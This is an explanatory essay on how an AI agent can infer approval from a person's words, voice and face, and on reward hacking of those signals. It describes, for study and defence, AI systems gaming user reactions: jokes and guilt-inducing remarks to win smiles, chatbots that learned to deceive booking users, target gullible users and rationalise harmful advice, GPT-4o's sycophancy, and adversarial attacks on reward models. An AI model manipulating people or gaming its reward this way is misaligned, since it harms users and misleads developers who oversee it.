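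Fitting one reward model to all the feedback worked much better than training separate models and averaging their rewards. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the best possible, the joint method scored 100 in a grid world with a cliff, while averaging scored 55. Separate models put their rewards on different scales, so an average of them can be almost meaningless. However, adding more types of feedback did not always help. In a simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 116, compared with 94 for all four types together.

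Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the model of one type of feedback is wrong. In the two grid worlds they report in detail, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance when the model of comparisons, ratings or stops was wrong, but only 38% to 50% when the model of demonstrations was wrong.

All the feedback in these tests was simulated, and the simulation did not model politeness. The method assumes that the types of feedback are independent given the reward, an assumption that masking breaks. A developer could still use it for faces and voices by adding a joint likelihood for signals that politeness affects together.

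### When at least one model is wrong

Multiplying likelihoods from two conflicting sources can favor an option that neither source favors. Suppose pasta is also on the menu for Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always picks cake. The model of her words gives toast a likelihood of 0.949, pasta 0.05 and cake 0.001, and the model of her choices gives the same numbers with toast and cake swapped. The products are 0.00095 for toast, 0.00095 for cake and 0.0025 for pasta. After rescaling, the robot assigns a 57% probability to Alice wanting pasta.

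The arithmetic is correct, and pasta would be the best explanation if both models were right. But two confident, contradictory answers strongly suggest that one model is wrong, so an agent should become less certain and consider a broader set of reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose four properties that this set should have.

The first method allows for a signal to be right about one feature and wrong about another. Suppose the owner's words suggest that they value clear counters and don't care about spices, while their voice suggests the reverse. The robot should also consider that they value both, or neither.

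Conflicting evidence can also involve a trade-off. An assistant can book Alice one of four flights: $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours, or $9 for one hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she usually buys the cheapest. If a dollar and an hour matter equally to her, the $2 flight is best. If an hour matters twice as much, the $6 flight is best. The assistant should keep all four options open and ask her.

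The third goal is for the result to remain informative. If both sources indicate that the mugs should go by the kettle, the robot should put them there without checking further. The fourth goal is balance. The behaviour each source supports should be about equally common among the possibilities, so that a source with larger numbers doesn't outweigh the other.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with behaviour instead of averaging the reward functions directly:

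1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours. Each pursues the first source's reward function with probability b, and otherwise the second's.
3. Apply inverse reinforcement learning to the whole set, as if one person with one reward function had produced it. This gives one possible reward function.
4. Repeat with new values of b to build up a distribution.

If b is 0.7 and the algorithm simulates ten meals, about seven will be toast and three cake. Step 3 then looks for a single reward function that would lead someone to eat that mix.

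Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that every reward function MIRD produces leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of what the two sources recommend. An agent pursuing any of these reward functions will therefore do at least as well, on average, as if it had followed the worse source. MIRD satisfies the third and fourth desiderata but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, uses every mix-and-match combination of the sources' weights in step 2. It satisfies the first, second and fourth, but only a weak version of the third.

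One experiment compared these methods with five simpler ones in a toy kitchen. An agent there can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it can't reverse any of these steps. Its planner penalizes any action that would make a possible reward harder to obtain later. The agent can therefore start on a useful plan and pause before it closes off an option.

In one test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which suits cake and toast but rules out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it kept the flour, so pasta was still possible. Which choice is better depends on whether both sources might have exaggerated and pasta might be the true favourite. An agent therefore can't fully protect against mistakes and fully use the evidence at the same time.

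In another test, both sources favoured cake. The agent baked one under every method except a version of Bayes' rule with normally distributed errors. That version left about a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake, so the agent did nothing. When one source rewarded toast much more than the other rewarded cake, adding the two rewards always produced toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at keeping both options open, though they sometimes left the agent idle when it should have made dough.

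Every result comes from one small grid world and five random seeds, and the researchers did not test how well the methods help an agent choose questions. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for a household robot, because both sources can be wrong. If the owner's words are only a convention and their tone of voice is a reaction to work, both are wrong about the kitchen, and so is any mixture of them. MIRD's equal treatment of the sources could also be a drawback, since a very polite owner's thanks deserve less weight than the owner moving the mugs back. A developer could correct this by drawing b from a distribution that favours the more reliable source.

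### Deferring, overriding and asking

After estimating the probability that a person approves, the robot still has to choose what to do. When the person's words and reactions conflict, it can defer to the words, act on the reactions, or stay uncertain and ask the person.

Deferring to a person's words protects their autonomy as well as improving accuracy. People control their words more than their voice or face, and they use words to decide what others may act on. An owner who dislikes the new layout but tells the robot to "leave it" may be sparing a partner who asked for the change, or may want to give it a week. They are entitled to do that without explaining themselves to the robot. If the robot overrode them because of a twitch, they would have to guard their expressions in their own home, and they would lose their most dependable way to control the robot.

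This argument is strongest for instructions. "Leave it" decides what happens to the mugs, whereas "that's great" only reports an opinion, which the robot can doubt while still respecting the speaker. It can leave the kitchen alone as the owner asked, keep its estimate of approval at 43%, and not treat the thanks as permission to start on the bathroom. The argument is weaker when the words aren't freely chosen, as with a frightened child or a patient whose visitor answers for them.

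Acting on a person's reaction rather than their words makes sense when delay is dangerous and stopping does little harm. If the owner says "carry on" and then flinches as the robot swings a hot pan past them, the robot should stop, whatever caused the flinch. Undoing changes to the kitchen because the owner's voice sounded flat is much harder to justify, since cues to insincerity are weak. Trusting reactions over words would also give an agent that can influence reactions a reason to do so.

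Asking is the obvious compromise, but it is useful only if some answer would change what the robot does. Suppose rearranging the bathroom in the same style is worth 1 to an owner who likes the new kitchen and −2 to one who doesn't. The robot should go ahead only if the chance of approval is above two-thirds. In the masking example, the owner praised the kitchen and smiled, and the chance was 62%, so the robot should leave the bathroom alone. The robot that treated the channels as independent had reached 73%, so it would rearrange the bathroom.

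Suppose the robot now asks, "Do you really like it?", and that approving owners and maskers both say yes 95% of the time, while open critics say yes 10% of the time. A yes raises the chance of approval from 62% to 63%, and a no lowers it to 58%. Neither answer crosses the threshold, so asking doesn't help the robot decide. Asking misleads a robot that treats the signals as independent, because a yes raises its estimate from 73% to 83% even though the answer only repeats the politeness it has already heard. The robot arm that asked users whether everything was going according to plan ran a similar risk.

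When one answer to a question is kind and the other is critical, the owner will give another polite answer. The robot can instead offer two plans as equally easy: "Shall I set up the bathroom like the kitchen, or keep it as it is?" Suppose approving owners choose the new style 90% of the time, maskers 30% and open critics 10%. The chance of approval would then rise to 83% if the owner chose the new style and fall to 19% if the owner chose the old one. The robot would go ahead only if the owner chose the new style, so asking is worth about 0.34 on the same scale, and the robot should ask if the harm from interrupting the owner is less than that.

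The improvement depends on maskers feeling free to choose. If the robot sounds proud of its kitchen, they may go back to giving the kind answer 95% of the time. So a developer would have to test the wording with people who have a reason to be polite.

Jeon and colleagues give a general rule in which the agent asks for the type of feedback it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, with an optional penalty for taking up the person's time. In their tests, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best choice also depends on β, and that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people make many mistakes. A robot that overestimates how candid its owner is would therefore both misread the answers and choose the wrong questions.

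It also matters when the robot asks. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that people don't want a household robot that must learn how they like their walls painted before it will bake a cake. If the owner has just come home after a bad day, the robot can wait until the weekend to ask about the bathroom. Meanwhile, it can keep a photograph of the old layout and leave the spice rack intact so that it can still put everything back.

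## Whether an agent rewarded for reactions works on the easiest one

So far the robot has used its owner's reactions as evidence about what the owner wants. Developers can also combine the owner's words, voice and face into one score and train the robot to raise it. The robot can then raise the score by gaming a channel, which means increasing the approval read from that channel without doing what the owner would approve of.

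The robot can raise its score by changing what the person displays, with a joke, a compliment or a remark that makes it awkward not to be polite. It can also make the model that reads the display detect a smile when there is none. A developer can tell which has happened by asking people to count the smiles in the recordings. If the score has risen but the count hasn't, the robot has made the model misread the display, whereas a higher count shows that the display itself has changed. Making the model misread the display includes attacks on a single input, which need their own remedies, but changing the display would work even if the model never misread a face.

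### The price of a smile

Suppose the robot's score is the average of a reading from the person's face and a reading from their words (all the kitchen numbers are invented). Arranging the cupboards better takes 10 units of effort and raises both readings by 1, so the score rises by 1. A joke takes 2 units and raises only the face reading by 1, so the score rises by 0.5. The robot tells five jokes instead of arranging the cupboards, because the same 10 units of effort then raise its score by 2.5.

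Pressure to be polite can pay even better than a joke.

| What the robot does | Effort | Face | Words | Gain in the average per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges the cupboards better | 10 | +1 | +1 | 0.10 |
| Tells a joke | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says "I spent all afternoon on this for you" | 2 | +1 | +1 | 0.50 |

An owner who hears that the robot worked all afternoon will probably smile and say something kind, whatever they think of the cupboards. Their words and face then agree, so a developer who looks only for conflicts between the two will find nothing wrong.

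The joke earns more reward for the effort than better cupboards only under certain assumptions. One is that the score adds the channels together, so that a gain in the face counts even if the words stay the same. Better cupboards raise a weighted average by 1 whatever the weights are, while a joke raises it by the weight on the face. Changing the weights therefore removes the joke's advantage only if the face gets 20% of the weight or less, and Mehrabian's formula gives it 55%.

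The example also assumes that the robot is free to put its effort into jokes and that the fifth joke gets as big a smile as the first. If each joke raised the face reading by half as much as the one before, the second would gain 0.125 per unit of effort and the third only 0.0625, so the robot would tell two jokes and then start on the cupboards.

Finally, the owner must not notice too often that the robot is joking to win approval. Suppose an owner who notices still laughs, but also makes a critical remark that lowers the words reading by 1, so the robot gains nothing from that joke. Even then, the owner would have to notice this in more than 60% of the jokes before the robot gained more from better cupboards.

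The effort a joke takes also depends on the robot's skill. If the robot is so clumsy that getting a laugh takes 20 units, it will do the cupboards, and it will switch to jokes only when that figure drops below 5. Developers may therefore see an early version work hard, then find that it tells jokes instead once they improve its conversation.

### What effort means for a trained agent

A robot doesn't get tired, so for a robot effort is partly the time a behaviour takes. Joking, for example, leaves less time for the cupboards. During training, effort also includes how hard a behaviour is to discover, because a model can only learn from things it happens to try.

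Language models offer some evidence that training favours easy rewards. Developers often combine several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one reward is much easier to earn, the model often concentrates on it regardless of how the rewards are weighted. *COPO* (2025) describes the same problem in models that quickly learn the required format but neglect their reasoning. These tasks don't involve a person whose feelings the model could manipulate, so they support only the general claim about easy rewards.

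A common training method can make the problem worse. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model answers the same question several times, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's total, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the robot greets its owner in two ways. The first greeting gets neither a smile nor praise, so its total is 0. The second totals 1 if it gets only a smile, or 2 if it gets both. Its final score is 0.71 in either case, so training pushes the robot towards a smile alone as strongly as towards a smile and praise together.

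Liu, Dong and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately before adding them. A greeting that earns only a smile still scores 0.71, but one that earns both rewards scores 1.41. The agent therefore benefits from earning both, though a joke still gets half the score for a fifth of the effort.

They also recommend giving the easier reward only once the harder one has passed a threshold. In the kitchen, smiles could count only if the mugs were still in their new place a week later. Jokes would earn reward again as soon as the layout passed that test, so the threshold would have to be as high as the quality the owner wants.

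### Paying for several measured tasks

Economists studied this problem in human workers long before anyone trained a chatbot. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who pays a worker partly according to several measures of performance:

wage = fixed pay + a₁ × measure 1 + a₂ × measure 2

Here a₁ and a₂ are what the employer pays per point on each measure. The worker chooses how to divide their effort by weighing the expected wage against the burden of the effort. Raising the pay for one measure therefore makes people work harder and also draws their attention away from everything else.

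Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right. The harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should pay for performance in other tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

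In the kitchen example, the two measures are the readings from the face and the words, and a₁ and a₂ are their weights in the score. Drilling basic skills is still teaching, but the joke does nothing for the cupboards. The joke is closer to another case their model allows, in which a measure responds to something the employer doesn't want, such as manipulation of the accounts. They also mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test. This raised the scores without teaching the pupils anything, much as the robot gets a smile without improving the kitchen.

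It is harder to give a robot the equivalent of a fixed wage. Teachers on a fixed wage still teach, out of interest, pride or habit, but a robot that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from that reward. The closest alternative is to train the robot on something other than reactions, such as demonstrations, and to use reactions only as evidence of approval.

That change can remove the incentive to joke. Suppose the owner laughs at 90% of the robot's jokes whether or not they like the kitchen. A robot that includes its own joke in its model of the owner will give the laugh a likelihood ratio of 1, so the joke can't raise its estimate of approval. If the model leaves out the joke, the robot will mistake amusement for approval. The protection therefore depends on the model covering every way the robot can make its owner smile.

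Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict workers' private activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure. A developer could apply this by letting the robot joke at dinner but not while it waits for a verdict on its work. Another of their results supports putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. One system could then load the dishwasher and lose points for broken plates, while a second talked to the owner and earned nothing for smiles.

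### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language together. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

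Hibbard's proposal had some safeguards. He warned against maximising average happiness, because that could reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people. He also suggested that machines could learn to predict future happiness, and could value health and wealth too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researched the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2003 that a machine rewarded for people's reactions could earn its reward by giving them a drug he called "euphoride", or by replacing them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. It would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, freedom and friends, and unhappy when they are addicted to drugs. He added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that this had never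 tempted him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Long-term prediction rules out tricks that wear off or do harm later. But a machine with an accurate model of the world would predict that recordings can produce happy voices just as loving families can, and would choose whichever gave it more reward. The example of the wife's voice assumes what it is meant to prove. Hibbard rejects the tape recording because he cares about his wife, and her voice is only a sign of how she feels, but the machine he proposes would be rewarded for the sign itself.

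The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that the machine could tell human smiles from molecular smileys and still classify both as smiles, depending on the examples it had learned from. A young machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, it will count far more smiles than frowns, even if a few programmers frown.

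By then, Hibbard had dropped the idea of fixing the machine's recognition of happiness in advance. In his 2004 version, one process kept learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement, while another learned how to make people happy. In a further message under the same title, Hibbard (2006) argued that people broadly agree about what counts as a human, so a machine reinforced for agreeing with them would learn not to count smileys. Yudkowsky thought agreement had the same problem, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could stand in for it.

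The model that recognises happiness mistakes smileys and chirping speakers for the real thing. Hibbard was right that a better model would reject them, though Yudkowsky was also right that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee one. But even with perfect recognition, a machine could get smiles without pleasing anyone. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that classifies every smile exactly as Hibbard would. Once powerful enough, he writes, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. Until then it would seem to work well, because it would be too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. The clumsy robot that does the cupboards because it can't tell a joke is a milder case of this.

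In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that his proposal had a serious flaw, which was that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the separate argument about smiley faces wrong, and now moot.

Improving the measure of happiness does not remove this flaw. A machine that recognises real happiness would reject a face wired into a smile, but might accept happiness produced by a drug. One that measures long-term satisfaction might reject the drug, but would accept the satisfaction of people it had altered to be content with very little.

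In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard therefore proposed judging possible futures by the values people hold now. A first system learns a model of people and their values without acting. A second system then acts, using the model to predict how those people, as they are now, would rate each possible future from 0 to 1.

Suppose the owner rates the present kitchen at 0.3. The robot could improve it enough that the owner would rate it at 0.8, or leave it alone and spend months persuading the owner that layouts don't matter, after which the owner would rate it at 1. A robot that judges the outcome by the owner's future values will choose persuasion. One that judges it by the owner's present values will improve the kitchen, because by those values the unimproved kitchen still rates only 0.3. Hibbard also counts only the people who exist when the second system starts, so that it can't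 gain by creating people who are easy to please.

This is an improvement, but the first system still has to learn people's values from what they say and do. If it mistakes a polite owner's thanks for approval, the second system will work toward a kitchen the owner doesn't want. Present values may also be a poor guide when someone would benefit from changing their mind. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AI should not engineer people's preferences. He left open how people today would rate futures in which their values had changed.

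### An experiment with simulated users

The main experiment on gaming user feedback used language models as the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers converted the users' reactions into the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make well-rated behaviour more likely in the next round.

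They chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A ticket, though the booking tool failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
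| Politics | Answers that matched their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it, so it was not limited to one small model.

In the therapy setting, the researchers made some users "gameable". These users rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges, and their backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice. The most important result for a household robot is that even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful urges only in them, while treating everyone else properly. The effect didn't require telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.

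A robot can gain from flattery even if it works on very few owners. Suppose flattery raises the score by 1 with 2% of owners and lowers it by 1 with the rest. A robot that flatters everybody loses 0.96 on average, so it won't do that. A robot that can recognise the 2% gains 0.02 on average by flattering only them. Nothing offsets this gain, and it is too small for most developers to notice in an average score.

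Standard tests did little to reveal the problem. Training often left the chatbots' sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged, and the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original when 2% of users were gameable. When the researchers let a chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, which a developer reading the reasoning might well find reassuring.

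One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This did not reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it did improve the chatbots' scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used a detailed list of principles and one that used a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

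The researchers describe this as the filter backfiring. That is fair if the main concern is detection, since a remark about the weather looks innocent. But the outcome may be better for the traveller, because deciding to stay at home is better than arriving at the airport without a ticket.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made users reward harmful behaviour, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but gives little evidence of how common they are. Testing real people in these settings would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The researchers point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

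The booking setting also differs from the kitchen because the booking tool failed, so the chatbot couldn't earn approval by doing the job. It could only tell the user an unwelcome truth or use some kind of trick. The experiment shows that training produces tricks when honest work can't succeed, but it doesn't show that an agent will prefer an easy trick to honest work that would also succeed with more effort.

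### Real users, thumbs and hearts

Companies have trained chatbots on the reactions of real users, who can reward charm as well as good answers. The best-known case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a weighted score, adding a signal that is easy to raise can unintentionally reduce the influence of the others.

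OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just trained the model to increase. If flattery had earned the extra approval, the test would have counted it as a success. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

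The episode is weaker evidence about the ratings, because they were only one of several changes. OpenAI also suspects that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company would have to compare two versions of the update that differed only in whether they used them.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same episode, OpenAI blames the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that users tire of, but it would not stop a chatbot from keeping people satisfied by making them dependent on it, a milder version of the flaw Hibbard found in his own proposal.

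An experiment at Meta came closer to isolating one signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can add to a reply from the company's chatbot. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and gave each at least a million prompts from real users.

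| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which describes the 28% rise as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The moderate version lost only a little helpfulness, so the trade-off may be acceptable at a low weight.

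The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot also began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This makes sense because, as Han, Chen and colleagues found, users often give a heart to close a conversation on a warm note. A fond goodbye normally follows a good conversation, but the chatbot learned to add one whether or not the conversation had been good.

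Real users gave more hearts, so the chatbot changed what people displayed, rather than only exploiting errors in the model that predicted hearts. The overall figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from goodbyes, from the warmer tone, or from replies that people really valued.

The increase is also small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Hearts don't measure whether the users who received the other messages found the new tone charming or tiresome.

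### The test that nobody has reported

None of these studies trained an agent on a score that combined real people's faces, voices and words. Williams and colleagues used text from simulated users, OpenAI used thumbs ratings, and Meta used heart reactions. Faces may be easier to game than hearts, because people tap a heart deliberately but can smile before they have formed an opinion. Or they may be harder, because a false compliment that earns a thumbs-up from someone in a hurry could still make them wince.

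The difficulty assigned to each reaction in the kitchen example is also a guess. With a very polite owner, praise might be the easiest reaction to get, since the owner gives it for almost anything. A developer would need to measure how much a joke, a compliment and a real improvement each change the owner's words, voice and face, and how quickly the effects fade.

Researchers could run the missing test by extending the taxi experiment, in which observers won or lost money depending on how a simulated taxi drove. They could let the taxi talk and train it on a score that combines the observers' faces, voices and remarks, while using the money to measure how well it drove. One group would watch a silent taxi, to show what the score rewards when the taxi can't joke. Other groups would watch talking taxis trained on scores that give the face different weights. If the talking taxis earned higher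 scores but less money than the silent one, they would be gaming the observers' reactions. People could then count the smiles in the recordings to check whether the taxis had changed the observers' faces or the software had misread them.

Even the silent taxi could learn to drive into parked cars if smiles had enough weight in its reward, because the original observers often smiled when it crashed.

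## How a combined reward model fails through one channel, and how to protect it

A robot can also raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the software that reads its owner's face. Experiments suggest that when a reward model combines words, voice and face, two correctly read channels often fail to outweigh a misread one.

### One corrupted input against two good ones

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested models that combine three inputs. In one task, a model used the text, sound and video of film reviews to judge whether each passage was positive or negative. The researchers attacked one input at a time, making a small change calculated to cause as much error as possible. In the text, they replaced one word per sentence.

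| Input attacked | Standard model | Model with the researchers' defence | Model that leaves out the attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Sound | 56.9% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| Video | 51.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Text | 39.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

When the researchers attacked the text, the standard model did worse than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, even though its sound and video were intact. Averaging the outputs of three separate models, one for each input, was no safer, with accuracy falling to 35.5% when the text was wrong.

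An average fails because nothing limits how far one reading can move it. Suppose the readings from the owner's words and voice are both −1, and a corrupted face reading is +9 (all the kitchen numbers are invented). The average is +2.3, so the robot infers approval even though the words and voice both signal displeasure. The median would still be −1.

Yang and colleagues edited the recordings and knew exactly how the model worked. A household robot can't edit its camera images, but it can choose where to stand, which lights to switch on and when to look at its owner. If the software wrongly classifies faces lit from below as smiling, training will reward the robot for switching on the lamp under the cupboard. Trial and error is much worse at finding such errors than the researchers' calculation, so their figures describe a worst case rather than what a robot would normally achieve.

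Their defence adds a small network that compares the three inputs and estimates the chance that each is the odd one out, or that all three are fine. The model also learns four ways of combining the inputs. One uses all three, and each of the others ignores a different input. If the network estimates an 80% chance that the face is the odd one out, the combination that ignores the face gets 80% of the weight. The researchers trained these parts on intact recordings and on attacks aimed at the defended model, but left the networks that process each input unchanged.

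In the film reviews, the network identified the attacked input 86% to 95% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was less reliable when the task was recognising actions in kitchen videos, where sound, motion and image contain more distinct information. There it identified 73% to 89% of attacks and wrongly flagged a third of the intact clips as attacked. The method needs inputs with overlapping information, and Yang and colleagues tested it only with three inputs and one attack at a time.

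The defence has a more serious problem when it is used for reading people, because a real conflict between channels looks like a fault. If a displeased owner politely smiles and says kind words but sounds flat, only the voice shows the displeasure. Because the voice disagrees with the words and the face, the defended model would ignore it and become more confident that the owner approves.

A developer could avoid this by looking for faults within a channel instead. Readings from two cameras pointed at the same face should agree on whether it is smiling, whatever the owner feels. If they differ, a camera or the software is faulty, and the robot can ignore the face without assuming that the voice and words must match it. This wouldn't help if both cameras used the same software and it misread both images.

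### Models that learn to use only the text

A model can also depend on one channel because its training never required the others. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that score answers to questions about pictures. Those models' channels are the picture and the text, but a model that reads an owner's words, voice and face could fail in the same way.

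The researchers used three collections of answer pairs, each pair with a better and a worse answer. They trained a model on each collection and tested it on all three. The models chose the better answer 91.4% of the time on new examples from the collection they had trained on, but only 68.1% of the time on the other two.

To find out why, the researchers trained copies of the models without the pictures. Accuracy on familiar datasets fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Even models trained with pictures lost only 2.8 points when tested without them, so they had learned to judge the answers mostly from the text.

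In one collection, for example, the worse answers were good answers with errors added, and these errors often introduced descriptions unrelated to the question. A model could therefore learn to treat irrelevant description as a sign of a bad answer, without checking whether the description matched the picture. The model trained on this collection scored 100% on familiar data and 47.8% on one of the other collections, slightly worse than guessing.

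Li, Wen and colleagues then measured how much the shortcut mattered on unfamiliar data. For each text-only copy, they split the test questions into those it got right and those it got wrong. The full model's accuracy was 39.5 points lower, on average, on the questions the copy got wrong. Some of that gap would probably remain in a model that used pictures properly, because questions one model gets wrong tend to be harder for others. The small loss from removing the pictures is clearer evidence of the shortcut.

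Their remedy trains the full model and a text-only copy side by side, and gives each example this weight:

weight = text-only model's loss / (text-only model's loss + full model's loss)

The loss measures how badly a model did on the example. If the text-only model has a loss of 0.1 and the full model has a loss of 0.3, the weight is 0.25. If the text-only model's loss is 0.9 and the full model's stays at 0.3, the weight is 0.75. Training therefore concentrates on examples that are hard to judge from text alone. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell by about one point.

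The difference also affected which answers the models selected. In one test, a reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each question. Its choices scored 39.9 after ordinary training on human corrections and 44.5 after reweighted training. Answers chosen without a reward model scored 43.4.

A developer could run the same check on a model that reads people by training a copy on transcripts alone. If removing the voice and face hardly changes accuracy, the full model is probably ignoring them. Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that their remedy would also work for other shortcuts if a suitable copy replaced the text-only one. But the remedy needs labels that sometimes contradict the words. If the labels are polite owners' own ratings, they will nearly always match the words, and the training data will contain few examples showing that kind words can be insincere.

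### Why several reward models can share a mistake

Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that each makes different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) found that this reduces reward hacking in language models, especially when each reward model has its own pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Averaging doesn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the reward models can make similar errors.

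*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit in a language model trained on school mathematics problems using the combined judgement of several evaluators. The model's accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the number of correct answers fell while the evaluators' scores kept rising.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains which shared errors matter. If every evaluator scores every possible response to a request one point too high, the agent still chooses the same response. If every evaluator scores only jokes one point too high, averaging leaves the error in place and the agent tells more jokes. Five models that read the owner's face will share this error if they all learned from labels by people who take smiles as approval.

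### Scoring by the lowest channel

A stricter rule is to score the owner's reaction by its lowest reading. A smile then doesn't raise the score unless the words improve too. In the earlier example, where better cupboards took 10 units of effort and a joke took 2, the joke alone adds nothing to the score if both readings start equal.

The robot can still game both channels. Suppose getting extra thanks takes another 3 units of effort. The joke and the thanks then take 5 units, half the effort of improving the cupboards, for the same gain. If getting the thanks takes 9 units, gaming takes 11 and the robot improves the cupboards instead. So the rule helps only when gaming every channel takes more effort than honest work. It doesn't prevent the remark about spending all afternoon on the kitchen, which raised both readings for 2 units of effort.

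The rule can even give the robot more reason to joke. If the words read 3 and the face reads 1, only the face affects the score. A joke that takes 2 units of effort then raises the score by 1, twice as much as it would if the channels were averaged. If an owner praises everything but rarely smiles, the robot would work mainly on getting a smile. Measuring each channel against what is normal for that owner would reduce this problem, but the robot would still focus on whichever channel was lowest that day.

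Good work can also lose its reward because of one misread face. Suppose the owner likes the new cupboards and all three channels should read +1, but the software mistakes concentration for disgust and reads the face as −1. Averaging the channels still gives +0.33, but taking the lowest gives −1. If the software misreads each channel 10% of the time, independently, 27% of good jobs will have at least one false veto. Adding a fourth and fifth channel would make the reward harder to game but raise that figure to 41%.

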